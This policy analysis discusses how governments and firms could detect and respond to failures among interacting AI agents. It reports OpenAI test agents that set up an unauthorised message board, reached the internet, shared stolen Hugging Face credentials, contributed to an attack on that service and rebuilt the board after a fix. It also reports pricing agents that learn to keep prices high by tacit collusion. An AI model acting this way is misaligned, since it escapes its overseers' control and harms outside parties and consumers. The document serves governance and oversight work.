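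Software can learn to keep prices high because it is profitable. Suppose two shops each sell a drink that costs them $1. If both charge $1.50, each sells 100 a day and earns $50. If both charge $1.70, each sells 90 and earns $63. If one shop then cuts its price to $1.50 and the other doesn't, the first sells 150 and earns $75, which is $12 more that day. But if the rival then matches the cut, both earn $50 a day, $13 less than before the cut. A program that expects its rival to respond the next day therefore has a reason to keep the price at $1.70, even without a message or promise from the rival.

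In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues put simple learning programs in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. They typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that sellers could make by acting as a single monopoly instead of competing. If a competitive seller would earn $100 and a member of a perfect cartel $150, each program would earn $135 to $145. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed very many rounds to learn this behavior, and the market was unchanging, so the experiment did not show that real sellers' software would do the same.

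The study of German petrol stations provides evidence from a real market. Where two stations competed, margins rose by the 28% in the earlier estimate when both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Margins took about a year to start rising, which suggests that the programs were learning. However, the researchers could not directly observe which stations used the software, so they inferred this from changes in how the stations set prices.

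Agents built on language models may not need a year. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents without a private channel matched one another's prices by reading a public list. Reid and colleagues add that owners need not intend this, because an agent told to maximise profit may find the strategy on its own. That makes it harder to prove that the owners had an agreement.

Prosecutors have had more success when competitors use the same software. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. The contracts with RealPage and the shared data gave prosecutors evidence of a kind that the petrol stations' prices did not provide. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would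 stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. The settlement included no fine or admission of wrongdoing.

New York and California changed their laws at about the same time. New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring another business to adopt a price such an algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case without strong initial evidence of an agreement.

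Neither law clearly covers two shops whose separately built agents only watch each other's public prices. If both agents ran on the same language model, a lawyer might argue that the model was a shared algorithm, but the shops would not have chosen it to coordinate. A general ban on matching prices would be too broad, because it would also stop sellers from matching one another's price cuts.

Some regulators can act without proving an agreement between firms. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes even if no firm has broken the law, and Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. These powers are probably the best existing remedy when agents keep prices high on their own. But a full British market investigation can take 18 months, and the authority needs a reason to look at the market before it can start one.

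### What official bodies knew before July 2026

Governments were warned that interacting agents could fail in new ways. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues published their first report, with Australian government support. It described six kinds of failure, including agents reinforcing one another's errors and agents built on similar models failing in the same way. It deliberately covered only agents under one organisation's control and left bargaining between agents with different owners to later work.

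The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from the same year, went further in listing collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should test for. Gardhouse, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, objects that the code gives no guidance on reducing risks that arise only between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for those risks.

In January 2026 Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents that warned that one agent's mistake could quickly spread to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries backed, followed in February. According to Reid and colleagues, it found that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents go wrong and that interactions between agents add risks.

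These publications correctly identified general kinds of failure months in advance, which suggests that preparation was possible. But they mostly gave advice, and a company could follow all the advice about its own agents without learning how those agents would behave with a competitor's.

### Who can act in each deployment tier

In the second Australian report, from August 2026, Reid and colleagues consider who is in a position to deal with each risk. They leave the legal questions to lawyers and make no policy recommendations, but their three tiers show where there is someone a law could require to act.

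| Tier | Who can act | What falls to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation | That organisation, which can change or stop every agent | Passing on lessons from failures that it keeps private |
| Federated: several organisations under agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared environment for the rest | Making different vendors' systems for identifying agents work together |
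| Open: no common authority | Each organisation for its own agents, plus groups that adopt voluntary standards | Identifying all agents, monitoring them as a group, and stopping a failure that crosses platforms |

In the singular tier, existing law has an obvious target, even if its definitions are too narrow. The federated tier depends more on contracts. The operator of a marketplace can require firms to test their agents together, share incident reports and keep compatible logs. The twenty clinics in the earlier example could avoid overloading their shared prescription service without a new law, because the service could set a limit in its terms of use. A contract is less helpful when everyone who signs it benefits from the failure, as sellers on a marketplace would if their agents kept prices high.

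The largest gaps are in the open tier. Engineers have written standards for proving an agent's identity, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this to websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site's identity. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has little reason to identify those that people run on their own computers. Without reliable identities, someone cheated by an agent may have nobody to sue.

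Even if every party involved could be identified, some harms would have no clear culprit. If a thousand agents each make a reasonable request and together bring down a public website, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A court may therefore find that no single defendant caused the damage.

Stopping such a failure raises a different legal problem. A company that runs a directory of tools for agents could shut it down to keep a malicious instruction from spreading, but that would also interrupt thousands of businesses whose agents were working normally. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection the company would have, so it might hesitate. Meanwhile, the instruction could spread through another company's directory, which the first company cannot close.

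## Measures that would reveal failures sooner

Regulators and companies can act only on failures that somebody has noticed and traced. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a workshop in Paris where 40 experts discussed how to govern interacting agents. The foundation's *New Memo*, published on 2 September, lists the five areas for action from the workshop. The table shows which part of the response delay action in each area would mainly shorten.

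| Action | What the memo proposes | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and registries of models | Attribution |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion | Detection |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Detection and taking effect |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Detection and attribution |
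| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing standards | Decision |

The memo did not settle who should carry out each action. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) advertised a seminar, to be held eight days later, on which organisations were best placed to do so.

### What an agent ID records

An agent ID links an agent to whoever is responsible for it. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of such an ID for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public page listing its name and type, the model and version it runs on, the person who operates it and the work it has contributed to.

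A marketplace could use similar records to investigate a correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 agents trade there, 200 of them run on the same version of one model, and 50 agents place absurd orders one morning. If the model were unrelated to the failure, about 10 of the 50 would run on that version. If investigators find that 40 do, they have good reason to suspect the model, and they know which company to contact. Without the records, they would have to ask the owner of each of the 50 agents which model it uses.

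Reid and colleagues recommend giving each copy of an agent its own ID and logging the whole chain of actions and messages. OpenAI's agents had no such IDs on the service where they built their first message board. OpenAI had given them all the same login, which by itself can't show which agent did what.

Identifying the agent that acted does not establish who is responsible for it, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that links each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. Such a register would help in a dispute like the one over the purchasing agent whose owner lowered its spending limit halfway through a negotiation. The European Union already requires registration, but only for providers of certain high-risk systems.

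### Who would issue and check the IDs

A government could run a central register of agents, as it does for companies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors cryptographic identifiers that operators generate themselves. An operator creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs its messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the public one. The signature shows that a message came from someone with the same secret key as before, but it doesn't identify that person. An operator could also generate a thousand identities in a few seconds. To make owners accountable, a bank, a marketplace or a public body would still have to check who they are.

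IDs also reduce the privacy of agents' owners. If every agent carried its owner's name, companies could follow a person's agent from a job search to a pharmacy. One compromise is to make IDs work like number plates, so that services see only a number and the registry reveals the owner when a court orders it. An agent could even use a different number with each service. But then only the registry could tell that an agent cheating on one marketplace had already cheated on another, which would make the registry powerful and an attractive target for thieves.

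In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) compare agent IDs to the transmitters that broadcast a ship's position, speed and ownership. Ports can turn away a ship whose crew has switched its transmitter off, and online services could similarly limit what unregistered agents may do.

Suppose a service allows 1,000 requests a day from a registered agent and 10 from an unregistered one. Someone who wants to send 1,000 requests a day without registering needs 100 fake agents. If new agents cost nothing, the limit achieves little. If the service requires a $5 deposit for each agent and keeps it when the agent misbehaves, the owner risks $500.

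An agent that uses a web browser may still pass for a person, and agents can use other people's identities. On 10 July an OpenAI agent found working access credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Investigators who relied on those credentials to identify the user would have started with 14 innocent account holders.

In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether agent IDs would work at scale, and listed cost and tampering among the unsolved problems. IDs are probably most useful at first on marketplaces and payment systems, whose operators can exclude agents without them. They would help much less in open environments, where attribution is hardest.

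### Testing agents from different companies together

An ID helps only after something has gone wrong, but joint tests could reveal some failures before companies release their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step toward joint testing in 2025, when they tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that no single team could think of all the useful tests. But the companies tested each model separately and did not test how their agents interacted.

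The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommended in 2024 that test environments contain several interacting agents. At the time, the foundation was running a contest with Google DeepMind and several universities to find out what makes an agent cooperative. A similar contest could include the agents that companies sell. A neutral host could connect them through the interfaces that customers use, so no company would have to hand over its model.

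Such a tournament could find failures that customers cannot see. Suppose 10% of negotiations fail when both agents come from the same developer and 13% fail when they come from different developers. Running about 1,800 negotiations of each kind would detect that difference roughly four times out of five, and a test host could run that many quickly.

The number of combinations grows fast, though. Ten developers make 45 pairs, so testing every pair this thoroughly would take 81,000 negotiations. Whenever one developer released a new version, the host would have to run another 16,200 to test it against the other nine developers' agents. Testing pairs would also miss failures that occur only when many agents interact. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) criticizes economic experiments with agents for often involving only two of them in a market with fixed rules.

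### A town run by 100 agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated 100 agents in a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and ran some of the businesses, whose owners could change prices and wages. They succeeded at these tasks about 96% of the time, so a test of each agent's basic competence would have found little wrong.

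The economy as a whole adjusted poorly when Regmi and colleagues raised the arrival rate of tourists from one every two hours to six an hour. Business revenue rose to 4.62 times its former level, as about 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. But total wages rose by only 3%, which could have been chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the prices of just 0.3% of their 3,981 menu items.

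Money given directly to the agents barely circulated either. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 of the agents 5,000 Nepalese rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still had 96.7% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The length of the test also changed the result. After two weeks, 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the rich stayed rich. After twelve weeks, 45% had moved, though this figure comes from only four runs. Replacing the model behind the agents changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues compared, so a test may need repeating whenever a developer changes the model.

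The experiment is useful mainly as a guide to what joint tests should measure. Testers who recorded only whether each agent completed its tasks would have missed the failure. The experiment does not show that real agents would freeze a real town's economy. The simulation was built with sticky prices, and agents used the tool for changing them only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues did not try reminding owners that they could raise wages, which might have fixed the problem. All the agents in a run also used the same model, so the experiment did not test agents from rival companies.

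### Reporting near misses

Tests will miss some failures, so companies also need a way to warn one another about problems that arise in use. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reports about AI, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. The hub would accept reports of events that caused harm and of events that plausibly could have.

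The proposed reporting hub would be run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not punish companies. One model for the hub is the confidential reporting system for pilots, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator as a neutral party. People could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and the forms would require as little information as possible. Companies that contributed could get earlier or fuller access to the data. Employees who reported a credible threat would have legal protection against retaliation.

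A useful report on a multi-agent failure should record which agents took part, which models they ran on, how they communicated, whether anyone had intended them to communicate, and what stopped them. Companies might leave out their customers' names and the content of most messages without making the report much less useful.

Voluntary reporting has a particular weakness when two companies' agents interact, because each company sees only half of what happened. Suppose companies report 30% of their near misses, and each decides independently. The hub would then receive both sides of a given encounter only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If similar encounters happened 20 times, the chance of getting both sides of at least one would be

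1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%

A voluntary reporting hub could work well for frequent near misses, but it would often receive a report from only one side of a rare one. If a law raised the reporting rate to 80%, the hub would receive reports from both sides of a given encounter 64% of the time.

Croxton and colleagues would also let researchers and members of the public submit reports. That could reveal collusion that companies don't want to report, and it would give the rejected job applicants in the earlier example a place to report what happened to them.

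A legal duty to report, like those in the bills before Congress, could reach companies that would rather stay silent. But a duty that applies only after someone has been harmed would not cover near misses. OpenAI is writing rules for its own staff that would cover them. The triggers for mandatory escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around restrictions, whether or not they do any damage. A public hub could adopt similar triggers.

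### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Staff may not report what they see, and outsiders usually see a model only when it is nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants outside assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

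In October, Anthropic started letting outsiders study information that it considers too sensitive to publish. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company would rather have outsiders publish their conclusions than publish the information itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about a similar role.

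The arrangement gives METR access to more information but does not necessarily let it publish more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, which relied only on Anthropic's own report.

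With the new access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to state that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore know evidence is missing but can't check the conclusions against it.

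Redactions like these could matter more for multi-agent failures, because other companies need the details to recognise the same failures among their own agents. However, Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors develop AI faster, and a description of how agents left one another messages might be less sensitive than that.

OpenAI's version is more limited. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

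In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors the same kind of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December the head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report, but Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work.

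These arrangements are still new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what assessors should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund their work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. An assessor that depends on a company for money or access may hesitate to report findings that would embarrass it.

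An assessor who looks for models evading their controls might well have noticed OpenAI's message board in May. But neither Apollo nor Transluce is assigned to examine how OpenAI's agents treat other companies' agents. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be the first to notice the same problem at both, if its confidentiality terms allow its staff to compare them.

### How much time a report in May could have saved

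The July attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how useful earlier reporting would be. Times in the table start from 11 July, when the break-in began.

| Possible trigger for a report | Date in 2026 | Distance from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and unauthorised internet access | About 26 May | 46 days before |
| Staff link a security alert to the message board | 27 June | 14 days before |
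| OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 5 July | 6 days before |
| The alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion | 19 July | 8 days after |

A report in late May would have come about six and a half weeks before the attack and nearly eight weeks before the alert that finally worked. Whether it would have prevented the attack depends on how quickly people responded. Suppose the team had taken 5 days to file the report, experts 10 days to understand it, managers 14 days to decide what to do, and engineers 7 days to do it. The remedy would have been in force after 36 days, on 1 July, 10 days before the attack. If the experts had needed 30 days instead of 10, it would have arrived on 21 July, after the attack was over.

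The team would first have had to realise that its observation was worth reporting, which is easier to see now than it was in May. OpenAI's timeline begins on 20 April, when an agent wrote a stray file to the service that later held the message board, but it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to have raised an alarm about that. The late-May observation was more serious because agents in separate runs were communicating and agents were reaching the internet, both of which OpenAI had meant to prevent. A report that mentioned only one of these would have been easier to dismiss.

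The report would also have needed to reach someone who could connect it with later signs. If the people leading OpenAI's response on 5 July had seen the May report, they could have recognised the outage as part of a pattern that began nearly six weeks earlier.

Those readers would also have needed to tolerate false alarms. Suppose one such report in 50 comes before a serious incident that costs $10 million, and pausing the tests to investigate costs $100,000. The expected loss from ignoring a report is $200,000, so pausing is worthwhile if it would prevent more than half of these incidents.

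Finally, experts would have had to understand that the problem was in the agents as well as the software. OpenAI's repair after the July outage did not stop the agents from starting a new message board. Experts who read the May report as a description of a faulty service would probably have recommended much the same repair. To prevent the attack, the experts would have had to conclude that agents with a habit of seeking one another out would look for another way to do it, and then persuade someone in authority to keep the tests from restarting.

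## Measures that would speed up action once a failure is known

Congress already knew which company was responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, so earlier detection would not have helped it pass a law. The quickest way to speed up both the decision and its implementation is to choose the response beforehand and let software carry it out.

### Automatic limits on agents' activity

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. Software would watch for a sudden rise in transactions, for one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource, or for agents creating new tools unusually fast. A mild response would raise the cost of transactions or limit how many requests the fastest agents can send. A severe one would pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was wrong.

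The operator of a shared service or marketplace is usually best placed to set the threshold, because it can measure total traffic and refuse requests. But a marketplace operator that earns a fee on every transaction has a reason to set the threshold too high, so a regulator may need to cap it. Reid and colleagues also suggest watching for agents that switch between marketplaces at the same time, which would require operators to share data.

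Serious failures are rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose a breaker trips wrongly on 1% of the 250 working days in a year and catches 90% of failures, which happen once in five years. Over five years it will trip wrongly 12.5 times on average and correctly 0.9 times, so

share of trips that are right = 0.9 / (0.9 + 12.5) ≈ 7%

Such a breaker can still be worth having. If a needless pause costs $200,000 and a correct one prevents $20 million of damage, the needless pauses cost $2.5 million over five years and the correct ones save $18 million. But staff may start overriding the breaker, as pilots were learning to ignore false terrain warnings.

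One remedy is to slow agents down at the first sign of trouble and stop them only at a second. Suppose the second sign appears in 10% of false alarms and 90% of real failures. About 39% of full stops would then be in response to real failures, but they would catch 81% of failures, compared with 90% if agents were stopped at the first sign.

Agents may also anticipate the limit. If the clinics' agents learn that their shared service starts rationing at 8,000 requests, each has a reason to send its requests before then. The service could remove this incentive by reserving a fixed share for each clinic.

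A pause also does not fix the fault. If a thousand agents run on a flawed model, they will still be running on it when the pause ends. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), which models a circuit breaker as a controller that sees only part of the system, concludes that only preventing a failure or removing the agents' shared exposure lowers the underlying risk.

Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler measure for markets, a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action. The same idea could slow a malicious instruction that doubles the number of agents it has reached each round. If a round takes one minute, the instruction reaches a million agents in 20 minutes. With a ten-minute hold on every message, it would reach only four in half an hour, the time OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a serious alert. A ten-minute wait could be fatal if an agent is calling an ambulance,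 though it hardly matters for an order of office paper.

### The power to suspend a system

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to act. A government with emergency powers can therefore put a decision into effect within hours.

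The order was also hard to challenge because the department relied on export controls and disclosed no specific national security finding. It cited a way around the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and already known. Some customers went almost three weeks without the models before Anthropic trained a filter to block the method and restored access worldwide on 1 July.

Few governments have a power designed for this purpose. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or an equivalent, but no public authority may use it. Vietnam's law, in force since March, lets officials require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

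An official who has this power still has to decide where to use it, because different companies control different parts of a running agent. The table is based on Perez's analysis.

| What somebody stops | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to a tool | Firm using the agent | The agent's attempts to find another route |
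| The server running the agent's program | That firm or its cloud provider | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and any requests under way |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Anything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

None of the 40 documents provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, and stopping it does not recall the payments it has already made.

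The order of the steps can also matter. In 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and, following railway instructions, left its engine off. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. An agent that stops after paying a supplier but before arranging delivery would do far less damage, though somebody would still have to arrange the delivery.

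The main objection to emergency powers is that other people depend on the agents. Suppose a fault makes agents on one model send payments to the wrong accounts, at a cost of $10 million a day. If 2,000 firms use the model and each loses $20,000 a day without it, suspending the model costs $40 million a day, four times the damage. If officials can instead order the firms to block only payments, at $2,000 each, the order costs $4 million, which is less than the damage it prevents. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow narrower orders like this, among other measures.

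An unjustified or too broad order can do lasting harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued a new one with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

Aviation has a better model for lifting a suspension. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later but required specified repairs to each aircraft before it flew again. A similar rule for AI agents could list the tests a developer must pass, so that a suspension would not last longer than necessary.

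Legal power alone may not be enough. Perez studied 1,213 recorded AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In roughly a third of those cases, somebody had a means of stopping it and did not use it. For systems that acted with little supervision, the technical ability to stop them was usually missing, though most of these systems were vehicles and robots. The database also covers only things that went wrong, so it probably leaves out many successful stops.

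### Caps on the number of agents

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) proposes outlawing large groups of agents. Davenport thinks people can supervise "perhaps fewer than ten" at once. A legislature could set such a cap, or a company could adopt its own. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because ten agents form 45 pairs that might communicate, while the 1,200 on OpenAI's message board formed 719,400.

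But OpenAI had meant those 1,200 agents to work alone, so a cap on teams would not have applied to them. The cap would have to cover all agents that can reach one another, and it is hard to know in advance which agents can. It would also miss failures among agents with many different owners. Each of the twenty clinics runs only one agent, well below any plausible cap.

A general cap of ten agents would also rule out projects like OpenAI's, which used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Davenport notes that researchers at Google DeepMind would rather have agents monitor one another, though they admit that nobody yet knows how.

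A cap makes more sense for dangerous tests with safeguards switched off. If OpenAI had split its 1,200 agents into 120 groups of ten that shared no services, an agent could have recruited at most nine others, though the separation between groups would have mattered more than their size.

### Liability, insurance and procurement

A company is likely to act faster if waiting costs it money. Suppose its agents do $100,000 of damage a day to outsiders. The company has no financial reason to hurry if it pays nothing, but if the law makes it pay half, every week of delay costs it $350,000.

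Courts are slow. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Liability therefore speeds up a response mainly by making companies expect to pay. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work less well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

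Liability weakens further when many agents cause a harm together. Suppose each failed renewal at the overloaded prescription service does $50 of harm, and a court divides the total equally among the twenty clinics. If one clinic's agent sends an unnecessary request that displaces someone else's renewal, the clinic pays only $2.50 of the $50. The service could deter such requests more strongly by charging $50 for each one during an overload, if it could tell which requests were unnecessary.

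In other cases a court may not know whom to charge. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a shared platform, so nobody can trace the harm to one person's choices. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says that a chain of responsibility may have no clear end, but suggests a court could still shift blame towards a firm that ran its agents under negligent policies. A clinic that ignored the service's overload warnings could be liable even if its own requests made little difference.

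Insurance can pay victims before anyone settles who was at fault. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that every agent carry insurance, with premiums that depend on its record and safety certificates. The insurer would pay for the damage and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. But *Acting with AI* (2026) cautions that insurance may make firms careless unless their liability depends on the precautions they take.

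Correlated failures are also a problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, and each pays a $12,000 annual premium. If the losses are independent, the insurer collects $12 million and pays out about $10 million in a typical year. If all the firms use one model that fails once in a century, the average annual loss is the same, but in the year of the failure the insurer owes $1 billion. The insurer will probably exclude such failures from coverage or charge more to firms that share a model. The higher price would at least give firms a reason to use different models.

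Procurement is quicker to change, because a large buyer can write new conditions into its next contract. A hospital group could require its suppliers' agents to obey a stop signal and to slow down when a shared service is overloaded. This works even when nobody knows who caused a failure, because the buyer only has to check whether the agent complied. The main drawback is that the conditions do not bind sellers who can do without the contract.

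Some firms are already acting without waiting for the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what its owner authorised, or deciding who is liable. Blocking prevents some failures, but it also stops customers from using agents that work.

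### Responses agreed in advance

Governments and companies could also agree in advance on what triggers a response, who acts and what that person may do. For example, a marketplace could decide that if failed negotiations stay at least 50% above normal for an hour, the manager on duty will limit each agent to ten offers an hour and review the limit the next day. A legislature could pass a rule that takes effect only once a regulator confirms that its trigger has occurred.

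Suppose that after a failure it takes 10 days to find the cause, 150 to agree on a rule and 30 to put it into effect, or 190 in total. If the rule had been drafted and firms had prepared for it beforehand, agreeing on it might take 3 days and putting it into effect 10, for a total of 23. Halving the time needed to find the cause would save only 5 days.

China has a general emergency framework it could build on. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Chinese emergency law also assigns responsibilities across four phases, from prevention to recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites work by RAND and Apollo Research on preparing for AI systems that escape control, but a plan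 for agents that collude or deadlock would need different triggers.

People also have to follow the plan. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. In February 2026 an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one case, but it suggests that practice and reminders are worth the small effort.

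The strongest objection is that a trigger written in advance may not fit the failure. The states' definition of a critical safety incident, for example, may not have covered the July attack. A legislature could let an official activate the plan for an unforeseen event. The measures would expire after 30 days unless the legislature renewed them, so a mistake by the official would not be permanent.

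### Checking the law while agents act

Even a prompt decision takes effect slowly if hundreds of firms have to change their agents separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes creating a public register of agents and attaching legal terms to each agent in a form that software can read. The software would check any act with legal consequences against those terms before the agent carried it out, and would block acts that broke the terms.

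The agent would also show its authority to other firms' systems, and withdrawing that authority would work as a "legal kill switch". In the earlier case of the buyer who lowered a spending limit halfway through a negotiation, checking the agent's authority at purchase would have stopped it from exceeding the new limit. A regulator could use the same mechanism to apply a new rule to every registered agent at once.

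The proposal depends heavily on how many firms join. If 60% of agents register and agents deal with one another at random, both sides will be registered in only 36% of deals. Somebody also has to translate the law into terms that software can apply, which is easier for a spending limit than for a duty to act reasonably.

Checks on individual acts would miss some multi-agent failures. Every request from the clinics' agents was lawful, so the software would have approved all 14,000 unless its terms referred to the total. Blycha and her co-authors are running simulations to measure how much harm the system prevents, but they had no results when they published the proposal in November 2026. They also want an independent body to run the register, because AI companies would have a conflict of interest.

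### A channel between the United States and China

No national regulator can suspend an agent that runs in a rival country. On 25 and 26 September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

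Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If Chinese officials found an American company's agents inside a power network, they would need to know whether the American government had sent them. American officials could use the channel to deny it, and could order the company to help. This might stop an escalation like the one in SIPRI's scenario, where two states' agents provoke each other.

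However, the officials who answer may not know anything useful. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, so officials in Washington probably could not have explained the attack to a caller. Even a truthful denial might not convince the other side.

The two governments have each described the channel in one sentence, without specifying when to use it, which office runs it or how quickly to reply. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents' summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. The governments could start by naming officials on each side, promising to reply within an hour and practising on invented incidents.

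### Which measures to adopt first

No study has compared these measures, so the ranking below is a judgement. Measures rank higher if they would save a lot of time, cost little and still be useful if the expected failure never happened.

| Rank | Measure | Delay it could save | Cost | Use if the expected failure never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responses agreed in advance | Weeks or months of deciding | Low | High, since much of a plan suits other emergencies |
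| 2 | Automatic limits on shared services | Hours to weeks | Low to moderate, mostly false alarms | High, since they also handle ordinary overloads |
| 3 | Emergency suspension with rules for restarting | Days to months | Low to prepare, possibly very high to use | Moderate |
| 4 | Procurement conditions | Hours or days, where they require a stop signal | Low | Moderate |
| 5 | US–China channel | Hours or days in a rare crisis | Very low | Moderate, for other misunderstandings |
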